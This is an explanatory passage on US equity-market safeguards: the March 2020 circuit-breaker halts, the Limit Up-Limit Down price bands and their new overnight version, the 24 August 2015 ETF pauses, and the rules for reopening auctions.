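| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

After every halt, the index again fell more than 7 percent below the previous close, and on three of the four days it closed lower than the level at which trading had stopped. The 15-minute halts evidently did not stop prices from falling further. The SEC never meant them to, and investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less than a month earlier.

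#### What the exchanges found

In September 2020, the SEC asked for a study of these events. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, produced it with advisers from BlackRock, Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street, Morgan Stanley and Virtu. The exchanges were therefore assessing their own rule with help from some of the largest firms that trade under it. The exchanges and FINRA concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

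To see whether traders came back after each halt, they compared the four days with January 2020, when markets were quiet, and with the turbulent weeks from 24 February to 1 May, excluding the four days. On the three days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together were about as large as opening auctions in January, so the halts did not seem to have driven buyers and sellers away. Every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The fastest restart was on 18 March, when all the stocks had been trading before the halt and the industry had already been through three others.

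The reopenings depended heavily on a few firms. The five most active in January's auctions handled a larger share of the reopening auctions than of the ordinary opening auctions in almost every group of securities. It's reassuring that these firms stayed in the market, since many market makers switched off their systems in the 2010 crash. But relying on so few firms could be a problem if a future shock hit one of them directly.

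To test whether the halts had calmed the market, the group measured how much the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer moved each second. The midpoint moved unusually fast early on the four days, then slowed to about the pace of the other turbulent days. After the halts, rising prices caused most of the trading pauses in single stocks, except on 18 March, when rises and falls caused about equal numbers.

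The study also found a problem in the futures market, where overnight rules prevented the E-mini from trading more than 5 percent below the previous close. The E-mini hit that limit before each of the three morning halts, so traders could tell that stocks would open sharply lower but not whether they would fall 7 percent. CME widened the overnight limit to 7 percent in October 2020. It also agreed to restart futures five minutes before stocks after a Level 1 or Level 2 halt, to give traders a current price before the stock auctions.

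#### The test for a magnet effect

In 2016 an SEC advisory subcommittee suggested raising the first threshold back to 10 percent, partly because selling in China had sped up as prices approached a 7 percent limit. The working group looked for signs of this "magnet effect" in US data. Since 1962 the S&P 500 had fallen at least 7 percent below the previous close on only 16 days. On 11 March 2020 the index was down 6.07 percent at one point but turned back before reaching 7 percent. On the days with halts, it kept falling well past 7 percent. The group argued that if the threshold had been pulling prices down, they would have settled near it, and concluded that the evidence did not support a magnet effect. The one member who had also served on the subcommittee agreed.

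Where prices end up afterwards is a weak test of the magnet effect. The worry is that people rush to sell before a halt, which would affect how fast they trade just above the threshold. There was no time for such a rush on 16 March and only a few minutes on 9 and 12 March. The index also came within a percentage point of Level 2 on 16 March, and the group counted its failure to reach 13 percent as further evidence against the effect. But that day's last slide began in the final 35 minutes of trading, when a 13 percent fall could no longer cause a halt, so nobody had a reason to hurry. That leaves 18 March as the only halt with enough trading beforehand to study, and 11 March as the only near miss.

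*Circuit breakers and market quality*, a paper published in May 2022 by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' global trade association, looked more directly at trading before the halts. It used detailed trade and quote records for the smallest companies in the S&P 500 and similar companies just outside it. It found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading right before the halts, the opposite of what a magnet would produce. After the halts, on average, returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. Companies inside and outside the index showed no significant differences.

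The federation has an interest in showing that its members' safeguards work, but not all of its results were flattering. Firms that normally provide liquidity were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a halt in a single stock. That makes sense, because a firm can usually hedge a position in one stock by trading others, but not when the whole market has just stopped. The result suggests that a broad halt can reduce liquidity even when prices are calmer afterward.

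#### What four halts can't settle

Both studies compared conditions before and after the halts, but markets that have just fallen 7 percent in a few minutes usually become calmer even without a halt. The SEC made this point when it reviewed the exchanges' study. Prices normally move most at the opening and less as the morning goes on, so a decline in volatility after an early halt could be the usual pattern. Three of the halts came so soon after 9:30 that there was little or no earlier trading to compare with. For some stocks, volatility seems to have risen after trading resumed. The SEC accepted that the halts had done no apparent harm, but it found the evidence inconclusive on whether they had calmed the market.

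The four events were also very similar, all Level 1 halts within eight trading days in response to the same pandemic. Nobody knows how traders would behave at a 13 percent decline, or as the index approached 20 percent and a closure until the next day. The approach to 20 percent matters most for a magnet effect, because a seller who fails to trade before Level 3 has to wait overnight instead of 15 minutes.

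### The permanent rule, and the years since

The SEC made the rule permanent on 16 March 2022, although it did not think the central benefit had been proven. It did so mainly because the halts had reached every stock in time, the market had reopened in an orderly way, and traders now knew what to expect. It kept the halt at 15 minutes because it considered that long enough to assess the market, and kept Level 3 because a 20 percent fall would force firms to rethink their trading anyway. It also thought that changing how the rule worked at the market's opening would add uncertainty for no clear gain.

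The approval came with conditions meant to keep the thresholds from going out of date, as they had before. The exchanges must take part in regular industry tests, and the most important trading firms must join at least one test a year. The exchanges must send the SEC a report within six months of any halt. They must also review the rule after any market fall of more than 5 percent, even if it does not trigger a halt.

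The US has had no market-wide halt since 18 March 2020. The largest closing fall since then came on 4 April 2025, when the S&P 500 lost almost 6 percent after the US government announced sweeping new tariffs. In the milder sell-off in AI shares in autumn 2026, the index lost 4.36 percent on 5 November, its largest daily fall since April 2025, according to the Japanese news report *米国株が急落、S&P500は4.36％安* (日本時事新聞, 2026). It fell another 3.7 percent on 20 November, according to *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (Associated Press, 2026). Neither fall was large enough to require a review.

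### Europe's alternative, and the crash of 2 May 2022

European stock markets have no equivalent of the 7 percent rule. The EU directive MiFID II requires each exchange to be able to halt or restrict trading in a security when its price moves sharply within a short time, but lets the exchange set the exact limits. Typically the exchange sets one range around the last price and a wider one around the price of the last auction. If the next trade would fall outside either range, the exchange stops continuous trading in that stock and holds an auction lasting a few minutes. Other venues can keep trading the stock during the auction. The main exchange has to tell its national regulator, which can arrange a wider halt, but no rule automatically halts the stock on every venue.

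This design reacts to trouble in one stock without stopping thousands of others, and it doesn't need an index. It also allowed European shares to fall steeply on 12 March 2020, when the STOXX Europe 600, an index of large and medium-sized European companies, lost more than 11 percent. The S&P 500 lost 9.5 percent that day, after a halt in US trading that morning. The comparison doesn't show that the halt limited US losses, because European investors were also reacting to a disappointing announcement from the European Central Bank that afternoon.

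The Nordic crash of 2 May 2022 is a better test because it began with a mistake rather than news. A trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but mistakenly entered one worth $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the bank in 2024, found that Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of this. The remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to sell it gradually over the day. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order, roughly 15 minutes after entering it. Stockholm's main index fell about 8 percent within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. Any interruptions to trading in individual stocks did not prevent a fall of that size, and the exchange let the trades stand.

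A Swedish copy of the US rule would probably have halted the market that morning, but only after a 7 percent fall, when most of the decline had already happened. The halt might still have been useful, because the program had sold less than one percent of what it had been given to sell and the bank needed time to notice. A single rule for all of Europe would have been less likely to trigger a halt, since broad European indexes fell much less than Stockholm's.

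A control inside the bank could have stopped the order before it moved any prices. Citigroup's system showed the trader a warning, but the trader could dismiss it without scrolling down to read all the alerts, and this human review failed to stop the order. The authority also criticised the bank for having no hard limit that would have rejected the whole basket, and for acting too slowly on its own monitoring alerts.

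## Price bands for single stocks

A market-wide halt depends on an index, so it isn't triggered when one stock collapses while the rest of the market holds steady. US regulators dealt with single stocks first. On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the Flash Crash, the SEC approved, on a trial basis, trading pauses for the stocks in the S&P 500. If a stock's price moved 10 percent or more within five minutes, the exchange that listed it paused trading for five minutes, and the other venues had to stop too. In September the SEC extended the pauses to the rest of the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, and to several hundred ETFs. Nearly all other stocks followed in 2011, with triggers of 30 or 50 percent.

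The weakness of this design was that a trade triggered the pause. Suppose a stock is trading at $25, with plenty of bids just below that price, and a typing error at one venue leads to a sale of 100 shares at $22, 12 percent below the market. Every venue then has to stop trading for five minutes, although nobody else thinks the stock is worth $22. The pause doesn't help the seller either, because the sale has already happened. The first pause under the new rule, on 16 June 2010, was similar. A few mistaken trades at about twice the market price stopped trading in the Washington Post Company, and the exchange later cancelled them.

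In April 2011 the exchanges and FINRA proposed a replacement called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD). It keeps the five-minute pause but first blocks trades outside a price band, and a stock pauses only if it stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. The SEC approved a trial in May 2012, the bands took effect from 8 April 2013, and the SEC made them permanent in April 2019.

### How the bands move

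The full text of the plan appears in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). Between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m., the operators of the two consolidated data feeds calculate each stock's reference price, the average price of its trades over the previous five minutes. The bands are set at a fixed percentage above and below the reference price. Every venue, public or private, must have procedures that prevent trades outside the bands. The opening, reopening and closing auctions on the listing exchange are exempt.

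The operators recalculate the average continuously, but it replaces the reference price only if the two differ by at least 1 percent. Each new reference price stays in force for at least 30 seconds. If the reference price is $25, the bands do not move until the average reaches $24.75 or $25.25.

Because the bands follow an average price, they stop sudden moves but let gradual ones through. If a large company's stock falls 10 percent at an even pace over an hour, its five-minute average stays about 0.4 percent above the current price. Even with the 1 percent rule and the 30-second minimum, the reference price is never more than about 1.5 percent above the market, so the stock stays well clear of the lower band, which is 5 percent below the reference price. If the same fall took a minute, the stock would hit the band about halfway down.

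The percentage depends on the stock's closing price the day before and on its tier:

| Previous close | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less |

Tier 1 contains the stocks in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, and exchange-traded products (ETFs and similar securities) that trade more than $2 million a day. Everything else is in Tier 2, including all leveraged products, which aim to multiply the daily return of an index. Their percentages are multiplied by the same factor. In the last 25 minutes of the day the percentages double, except for Tier 2 stocks above $3.

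### A $25 stock at its lower band

The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) illustrates the bands with a Tier 1 stock whose reference price is $25. Five percent of $25 is $1.25, so the bands are $23.75 and $26.25.

Suppose the best bids across all venues are 400 shares at $24.90, 300 at $24.20 and 1,000 at $23.50, and a fund sends a market order to sell 1,500 shares. The first 700 shares sell at $24.90 and $24.20. The next bid, at $23.50, is below the lower band of $23.75, so no venue may execute a trade against it, and the data feed marks it as non-executable. The exchange can display the remaining 800 shares as an offer at $23.75.

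The best offer in the market now equals the lower band, which puts the stock into a limit state. The feed operator stops updating the bands, and a 15-second countdown begins. Trading can continue during the countdown, and anyone who thinks the stock is worth more than $23.75 can buy the fund's shares at that price.

The stock leaves the limit state if, within the 15 seconds, buyers take all 800 shares or the fund cancels whatever remains. The operator immediately calculates new bands from the average price over the last five minutes, including the time in the limit state. If the average is $24.60, the new bands are $23.37 and $25.83. The bid at $23.50 is now inside the bands, so the price can keep falling if there are more sellers.

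If any of the shares are still on offer after 15 seconds, the listing exchange must declare a trading pause. For five minutes no venue may trade the stock, though traders can still enter and display orders. The listing exchange then tries to reopen the stock with an auction, whose price becomes the new reference price. An auction at $22.80 would give bands of $21.66 and $23.94. A stock can therefore fall well below its old band if buyers won't pay more, but only after a five-minute pause in which traders can find out why. The same rules apply to rises, except that the trigger is a bid resting on the upper band.

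These rules would prevent the mistaken sale at $22. The careless seller would get at least $23.75, and other traders would have 15 seconds to notice a bargain. A mistaken order can still pause trading in a stock if it is too large for buyers to absorb in that time, as parts of Citigroup's order in 2022 might have been. The protection also depends on the bands being correct, and on 3 June 2024 the bands for some stocks were wrong. Exchanges now let almost all trades inside the bands stand.

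A stock can also have trouble trading when no offer is resting on the band. Suppose the best bid is $23.50 and the best offer is $26. Nobody can sell to the bidder, because the bid is below the lower band, but buyers can accept the offer, which is inside the bands. Under the plan, this is a straddle state. It doesn't start a countdown, but the listing exchange may pause the stock if its trading looks abnormal.

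### What happened in 2025

The Operating Committee, in which each exchange and FINRA has a seat, reports on the bands every year. Its latest report, from May 2026, covers all the trading days of 2025:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit states | 75,217 | 97,195 | +29% |
| Trading pauses | 8,787 | 10,763 | +22% |
| Pauses as a share of limit states | 11.7% | 11.1% | |
| Straddle states | 882,426 | 1,038,459 | +18% |

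On an average day in 2025 there were 389 limit states and 43 pauses, so about one limit state in nine led to a pause. The first 15 minutes make up less than 4 percent of the trading day but had 17 percent of the pauses. Straddle states were far more common, but the committee considers them much less important because most only reflect a wide gap between bids and offers before trading picks up.

The events were concentrated in the shares of smaller companies. The committee gives daily averages for each type of security, from which the rates in the last column follow:

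| Type of security | Number of securities | Limit states per day | Per 1,000 securities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies (Tier 1) | 1,013 | 20.8 | 21 |
| Other companies, $3 or more | 4,434 | 251.2 | 57 |
| Other companies, $0.75 to $3 | 984 | 39.4 | 40 |
| Other companies, below $0.75 | 268 | 61.6 | 230 |
| Exchange-traded products, Tier 1 | 1,308 | 7.0 | 5 |
| Exchange-traded products, Tier 2, no leverage | 2,471 | 8.2 | 3 |
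| Leveraged products | 293 | 0.2 | 1 |

Smaller companies with shares at $3 or more had about two thirds of the limit states and a similar share of the pauses. Shares priced below 75 cents reached their bands most often relative to their number, even though their bands were the widest in percentage terms. The thousand or so large companies together had only about 0.4 pauses a day, or roughly 100 in the year. Exchange-traded products made up 38 percent of all securities but only about 4 percent of pauses, although ETFs had been the worst hit in the Flash Crash.

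That contrast reflects the two periods more than the bands, because 2025 had no comparable crash. On 24 August 2015, when the market opened in turmoil, the bands triggered trading pauses in hundreds of ETFs, many of them repeatedly.

#### How much harm the bands prevented

The committee concluded that the 2025 figures gave no reason to change the bands. The counts support the narrower claim that the mechanism works as written and rarely has to stop trading altogether. Eight in nine limit states ended without a pause, which suggests that most shortages of buyers or sellers at the band were brief or ended when someone withdrew the order that had caused them.

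The committee's tables count all limit states alike, so they do not show how much harm the bands prevented. A band clearly prevents a loss when a broker's typing error would otherwise have made a customer sell at half price. The benefit is less clear when a large seller exhausts the bids and new buyers arrive ten seconds later, as they would have done without the band. If the company has just lost an important contract and the stock really is worth 15 percent less, the band delays a justified fall.

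A low conversion rate is just as ambiguous. It might mean that the 15-second wait filters out false alarms, or that the bands are too tight and keep catching ordinary price moves that resolve themselves. The number of limit states can also rise without any obvious change in the market. Among smaller companies with shares at $3 or more, limit states rose by about half in 2025, while the average volatility of quotes in smaller companies' shares fell by 1 percent.

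The counts also omit any limit states that the bands prevented by giving market makers the confidence to keep bidding, which many lacked in 2010. Preventing them may be the bands' main benefit.

A better test would be what prices did after reaching a band. If a stock was back near its old price a few minutes after touching the lower band, the band probably protected someone from selling too cheaply, but if it kept falling, the band only delayed the sale. Researchers could also compare companies just inside the Russell 1000, which have 5 percent bands, with similar companies just outside it, which have 10 percent bands. A sudden 7 percent fall would stop at the band for the first group but not for the second. The annual counts add little to the studies that the exchanges and SEC economists did during the trial period. According to the exchanges' 2026 filing, those studies found that the plan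 dampened volatility, and the SEC relied on them when it made the plan permanent.

### Bands for the night

The LULD bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Until December 2026 the big exchanges closed at 8 p.m., and investors who wanted to trade US stocks overnight used private venues. One of these, Blue Ocean, handled roughly 85 percent of overnight volume (Randall, *US exchanges launch 23/5 trading in significant shift for markets*, 2026). In May 2026, as the exchanges prepared to trade 23 hours a day, five days a week, they proposed a simpler set of bands for the new hours. The SEC received no comments on the proposal and approved it on 5 August (*Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment*, 2026).

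The overnight bands apply from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. They end at 4 a.m. because many companies publish results early in the morning, and the exchanges didn't want bands based on the previous day's prices to limit the market's response. The early morning session, from 4 to 9:30 a.m., and the evening session, from 4 to 8 p.m., have no LULD bands.

Each evening the listing exchange takes two reference prices for a stock, its official closing price and its last sale as of 7:45 p.m. in a standard trading unit, usually 100 shares. The lower band is 20 percent below the lower of the two, and the upper band is 20 percent above the higher. The second price is there because companies often release news after the close. There is also a minimum distance between each band and its reference price, which is $3 for stocks that closed at $1 or more and $1 for cheaper ones. Some examples show the effect:

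| Closing price | Last sale by 7:45 p.m. | Lower band | Upper band |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $25 | $20 | $30 |
| $25 | $30 | $20 | $36 |
| $10 | $10 | $7 | $13 |
| $2 | $2 | none | $5 |

For the $25 stock in the first row, the overnight range is four times as wide as the daytime one. For stocks below $15, the $3 minimum is more than 20 percent of the price, so the bands widen in percentage terms as the price falls. A stock that closed at $2 has no effective lower band, because subtracting $3 gives a negative price. The exchanges introduced the minimums so that cheap stocks would not have a range of only a few cents, but the bands do not protect holders of the cheapest stocks against a collapse.

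The bigger difference from daytime is that the overnight bands don't move, and a stock that reaches one doesn't enter a limit state or pause automatically. Venues don't execute trades beyond the band, and the stock can stay there until 4 a.m. Staff at the listing exchange may halt it, for example because of important news or because orders keep arriving outside the bands, but they don't have to. A halted stock stays shut for the rest of the night, because the exchanges expected too few orders at that hour for a reliable reopening auction and had no other way of restarting trading that they trusted.

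The night session relies on a person's judgement where the daytime rules use a 15-second countdown. That person can consider why a price moved. But someone has to be watching overnight, and a mistaken halt can stop trading for up to seven hours, compared with five minutes during the day.

#### Is 20 percent the right width?

The exchanges chose 20 percent mainly because private overnight venues already used it. They also examined trading on Blue Ocean, which rejected orders more than 20 percent from the last exchange price. Because those orders never became trades, the exchanges counted securities that reached bands like the proposed ones but set at 18 percent. The daily average was no S&P 500 stocks, 0.6 exchange-traded products and 0.4 other stocks, which together made up less than 0.1 percent of volume.

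The exchanges took this as a sign that the bands would rarely get in the way, but it also suggests that they will rarely protect anyone. The bands allow an investor to make the expensive mistake of selling a $25 stock at $20.50 in the middle of the night. The averages are also a poor guide to the nights that matter most, when serious news breaks and many stocks move at once.

According to Randall, the new session accepts only limit orders, so nobody can sell at a penny without having agreed to that price. This rule probably does more than the price bands to prevent the kind of trade that made the Flash Crash notorious, but the bands are a backstop against carelessly set limits.

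#### The stale-price objection

On 17 September 2026 the SEC held a roundtable on 24-hour trading, with sessions on market data and on how ready exchanges and brokers were, according to the agenda in Markets Media. Clancy (2026) reported in *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned* that participants warned the price bands could leave stocks trading at unrealistic values.

Suppose a company's stock closed at $25 and was still at $25 at 7:45 p.m. At 10 p.m. a competitor offers to buy the company for $40 a share, but the stock's upper band is $30. Anyone who has heard the news wants to buy at $30, not sell, so the only sellers are people who haven't heard it or who left an old order in the book. Without a band, competing buyers might have paid them close to $40. The latest published price stays at $30 or less until 4 a.m., so anyone who relies on it, such as a broker valuing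 a customer's shares, is using an outdated price.

During the day, the same news would put the stock into a limit state, and an auction could set a price near $40 within about five minutes. At night, only a halt can stop the stock from trading at the wrong price, and the halt lasts until morning. That would shut out investors in Asia, whom the overnight session is mainly meant to serve.

The exchanges had acknowledged in their filing that the bands might hold back justified price moves. They argued that protecting investors from wild trades in a thin market was worth it, that few stocks would reach the bands, and that trading in those that did could be halted. The point about rarity holds for an average night, but the objection concerns exceptional nights. The halt is a better answer, provided that staff use it quickly. Even so, investors are left with either a wrong price or no price, and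 neither is good. The exchanges seem to agree, since they describe the present bands as temporary.

#### The second phase

The exchanges plan to replace these bands with a system closer to the daytime one and aim to have it ready for the fourth quarter of 2027. Under the present plan, the bands will slide, so if the best bid stays at the upper band for a long time, the band will move up and let the price follow. This would solve most of the stale-price problem. The data feed operators will calculate the bands instead of the listing exchanges. The percentages may be lower and may differ between Tier 1 and Tier 2.

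A narrow band that stays fixed all night would block more justified price moves than the present one, but a narrow band that slides would slow a sudden fall without setting a floor under it. The right speed is hard to choose, because a band that slides too quickly will follow a mistaken order down, and one that slides too slowly will again be based on a stale price. The exchanges want evidence from the first phase before deciding, and will include it in the plan's quarterly reports, starting with the report for the first full quarter of overnight trading.

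#### The first night

Overnight trading started on schedule at 9 p.m. on Sunday 6 December 2026 on NYSE Arca, Nasdaq and other exchanges (Associated Press, *Wall Street was up all night*, 2026). The bands were due to take effect at the same time. Neither the Associated Press nor Randall mentioned a stock reaching a band or an exchange halting trading in a stock.

Trading was quiet that night. According to MarketWatch's *How 23/5 stock trading is going* (2026), trading in S&P 500 stocks from 9 p.m. on Sunday to the opening on Monday was about 51 percent higher than in the previous Monday's early session alone, but lower than in the early sessions of the Thursday and Friday in between. Bruce Markets, a private venue, traded 174 million shares that night, about as many as on other recent nights, so the exchanges don't seem to have taken much business from it.

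Overnight trading is still less than 1 percent of US share volume. It also costs more, because the gap between the best bid and the best offer is 3.1 times its daytime width for S&P 500 stocks and 2.5 times for ETFs, according to figures from the market maker Citadel Securities cited by Randall. Wider gaps and fewer orders make sudden price jumps more likely. But with so little trading, it could take many months for enough stocks to reach their bands to show how wide the bands should be in the second phase.

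## Restarting trading after a halt

A computer can halt trading in a stock by comparing two numbers, but restarting it requires buyers and sellers to agree on a price. When a pause ends, the latest price is the one that triggered it, and nobody knows whether that price is right. If trading resumes at a bad price, the stock can hit a price band again within seconds. This happened repeatedly on 24 August 2015, when 79 US securities each paused five or more times.

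### How a reopening auction finds a price

The auction that ends a pause executes the waiting orders at the single price at which the most shares can trade.

The $25 stock from the previous section paused at its lower band of $23.75. Suppose sellers enter market orders for 4,000 shares, and limit orders for 2,000 at $23.00 or more, 3,000 at $23.50 or more and 4,000 at $24.00 or more. Buyers want 2,000 shares at up to $24.00, 3,000 at up to $23.50, 4,000 at up to $23.00 and 5,000 at up to $22.00.

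| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24.00 | 2,000 | 13,000 | 2,000 |
| $23.50 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| $23.00 | 9,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| $22.00 | 14,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The stock reopens at $23.00, and everyone who trades gets that price, including the buyers who would have paid $24.00. Bids for 3,000 shares at $23.00 remain in the book, so the next seller can sell at the same price.

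Suppose instead that the sellers are the same but most of the buyers stay away. The only bids are for 500 shares at $23.50, 500 at $23.00 and 5,000 at $20.00. At $23.00 only 1,000 shares can trade, but at $20.00 all 4,000 shares in the market orders can, so the stock reopens at $20.00. Its new bands are $19.00 and $21.00. If other investors still think it is worth $23.00, they bid the price up to $21.00, and 15 seconds later the stock pauses again because its price is recovering.

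Exchanges try to prevent unreasonable prices with collars, which limit the price at which an auction can take place. But a collar that is too narrow can stop a stock from returning to a sensible price.

### The morning of 24 August 2015

Share prices had dropped in Asia overnight, and US investors expected losses on Monday. SEC staff described the morning in a research note, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the note's summary. The E-mini future fell to its overnight limit, 5 percent below Friday's close, and did not trade from 9:25 to 9:30. SPY, the S&P 500 fund, opened 5.2 percent down, was 7.8 percent down by 9:35, and was back above its opening price by 9:40.

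Many other funds fared much worse. In a report for the NYSE, *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) found that 320 exchange-traded products fell more than 20 percent below Friday's close at some point that day. On NYSE Arca, their main market, the volume of market orders in the first half hour was 7.7 times its July level. Many of these orders probably began as small investors' stop orders. According to the SEC staff, the number of exchange-traded product shares available near the best price was more than 90 percent below normal in the opening minutes. Some funds traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings, as SEC chair Mary Jo White told a committee of investors (Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*).

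The price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses on August 24, 2015, compared with 39 on a typical day. Of the 1,278 pauses, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. About 80 percent of exchange-traded products never paused. The 79 securities that paused five or more times had 552 pauses between them. One fund that held 100 of the least volatile stocks in the S&P 500 paused 11 times.

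#### Stopped on the way back up

Rising prices caused more than 60 percent of the pauses. The price bands were then twice as wide until 9:45 as for most of the day, so a large fund could fall 10 percent before 9:45 without a pause but rise only 5 percent after it. Wilson and colleagues found that 88 percent of the upward pauses came after the bands had narrowed.

NYSE Arca's collars slowed the recovery further. A fund could reopen no more than 5 percent from its last sale price if that price was $25 or less, 2 percent if it was between $25 and $50, and 1 percent if it was higher. The exchange later called these limits too narrow in a filing that the SEC published as *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2015).

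Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $60 a share, but a wave of selling has pushed its price down to $45, where it pauses. Assume that it reopens each time at the highest price the collar allows, and that buyers then immediately push it up to its 5 percent band:

| Pause | Highest reopening price | Next upper band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $45.90 | $48.20 |
| 2 | $49.16 | $51.62 |
| 3 | $52.14 | $54.75 |
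| 4 | $55.30 | $58.07 |
| 5 | $58.65 | $61.58 |

The fund needs five pauses and about 26 minutes to get back to $60, even if every investor knows all along what it is worth.

If the listing exchange had not reopened a security ten minutes after the pause began, other venues could resume trading without it. Some exchanges held customers' orders during a pause and others sent them back to brokers, according to *Traders, Start Your Engines*, an article by ICI, the trade association for investment funds. Orders that should have gone into a single auction could therefore end up in several places.

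Exchanges could restart trading before the data feed sent new price bands, which left a gap of a few milliseconds. Wilson and colleagues counted 4,059 trades outside the bands just after openings and reopenings that day. In some cases the price dropped sharply in that gap and trading in the security paused again at once.

#### How one stop spread to others

A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because market makers profit from any gap. If a fund is too cheap, they buy it and sell the stocks it holds. To do this they have to know what the stocks are worth and be able to trade them.

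On 24 August many stocks had no reliable price. By 9:35 the NYSE had opened only 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies, though other venues were trading them. Suppose half of a fund's holdings have paused or not yet opened, and a market maker thinks these stocks could be down 5 to 25 percent. The fund's value is then uncertain by 10 percentage points, as much as the width of a large fund's band in the first 15 minutes. If the market maker bids at the bottom of that range, the fund can fall to its lower band even if its holdings have not lost any more value. Once the fund pauses, firms can't use it to offset the risk of holding similar funds, so they bid less for those too.

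Market makers interviewed for the NYSE's report described this problem and several others. As in 2010, they worried that exchanges would cancel some of their trades, and some of their systems shut down automatically. The halt in futures removed another way to hedge, and short-sale restrictions in more than 2,000 securities made it harder to hedge a fund by selling stocks short.

Pauses in individual stocks were probably a smaller part of the problem than late openings and the halt in futures, since only 220 pauses were in securities other than exchange-traded products. The NYSE also had reason to play down its late openings. It pointed out in its report that QQQ, a fund that holds only Nasdaq stocks, traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37, although all of those stocks had opened at 9:30. This is a fair objection, since funds can trade without live prices for their holdings,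 as funds of foreign shares do every day while the foreign markets are closed. But the firms that trade funds of US stocks were used to live prices and suddenly had to do without some of them.

The SEC economists Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the pauses resulted from both a surge in trading volume and a drop in the supply of orders to trade against. Among otherwise similar funds, those whose prices usually moved with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause. Those with high turnover, meaning a large share of their stock changed hands each day, were less likely to.

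The pattern suggests that investors were rushing to sell the US market as a whole, and that funds with few regular traders could not absorb the orders. This helps explain why funds first paused, but not why so many paused repeatedly, which the collars and narrowing bands explain better. The ICI also blamed the reopening rules rather than the design of funds. That is to be expected from the funds' own association, but the number of upward pauses supports that view.

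A market-wide halt would have stopped stocks and funds together, but the S&P 500 never fell the 7 percent needed to trigger one. The index uses prices from each stock's listing exchange, so it used Friday's closing price for NYSE stocks that hadn't opened yet. It fell only 5.2 percent, while SPY's holdings, valued at current prices, were down as much as 8 percent.

### The new reopening rules

The exchanges responded with the Twelfth Amendment to the LULD plan, which the SEC approved in January 2017. It took effect that November, together with new auction rules at the listing exchanges. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment to the National Market* (2017), no venue may trade a paused stock until the listing exchange has reopened it and new price bands are in place. If a technical fault prevents the listing exchange from reopening the stock, other venues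 may resume trading it after ten minutes, with bands three times the usual width for the first 30 seconds.

The pause now lasts until the auction can produce an acceptable price. At the end of the first five minutes, the exchange checks whether it can fill all the market orders at a price inside the collar. If it can't, it extends the pause by five minutes and widens the collar only on the side of the order imbalance. After ten minutes, it can reopen the stock as soon as the orders balance.

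For stocks above $3, each step is 5 percent of the price band at which the stock paused. The $25 stock paused at $23.75, so each step is about $1.19:

| Time since the pause began | Lowest reopening price | Highest reopening price |
|---|---|---|
| At 5 minutes | $22.56 | $26.25 |
| First extension, to 10 minutes | $21.37 | $26.25 |
| Second extension, to 15 minutes | $20.18 | $26.25 |
| Third extension, to 20 minutes | $18.99 | $26.25 |

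In the earlier example with few buyers, the auction price was $20.00. The exchange now rejects that price after five minutes because it is below $22.56. If buyers for another 5,000 shares at $23.00 arrive in the next few minutes, the stock reopens at $23.00 after ten minutes. If none arrive, it reopens at $20.00 after 15 minutes, when the third extension lowers the limit to $18.99. The collar gives buyers more time before a large fall but does not prevent one.

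The upper limit stays at the old upper band, which fixes the main fault of the 2015 collars. A fund that had been trading at $100 and paused at $95 can now reopen as high as $105, whereas NYSE Arca's old collar would have limited it to $95.95.

NYSE Arca also added an order type that trades only if it helps fill a shortage of buyers or sellers in the auction. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2016) gives an example in which sell orders exceed buy orders by 10,000 shares and the auction price is $10.01. Buyers using the new order type with limits between $10.01 and $10.06 all pay $10.01, and the earliest orders are filled first until the 10,000 shares are gone. These buyers can therefore offer to buy without pushing up the price they pay. The exchange also publishes whether the auction could go ahead with the orders it has,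 so traders can see when more are needed. Traders can no longer ask for a reopening trade to be cancelled as clearly erroneous, which removes one reason for market makers to stay away.

These rules have drawbacks. A longer pause prevents investors from selling when they need to and makes any fund that holds the stock harder to value. Wilson and colleagues acknowledged the valuation problem but expected market makers to return sooner if they trusted the reopening price. The rules also make every venue depend on the listing exchange, which can fail, as the NYSE did when it missed opening auctions in January 2023.

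### Evidence that the repairs worked

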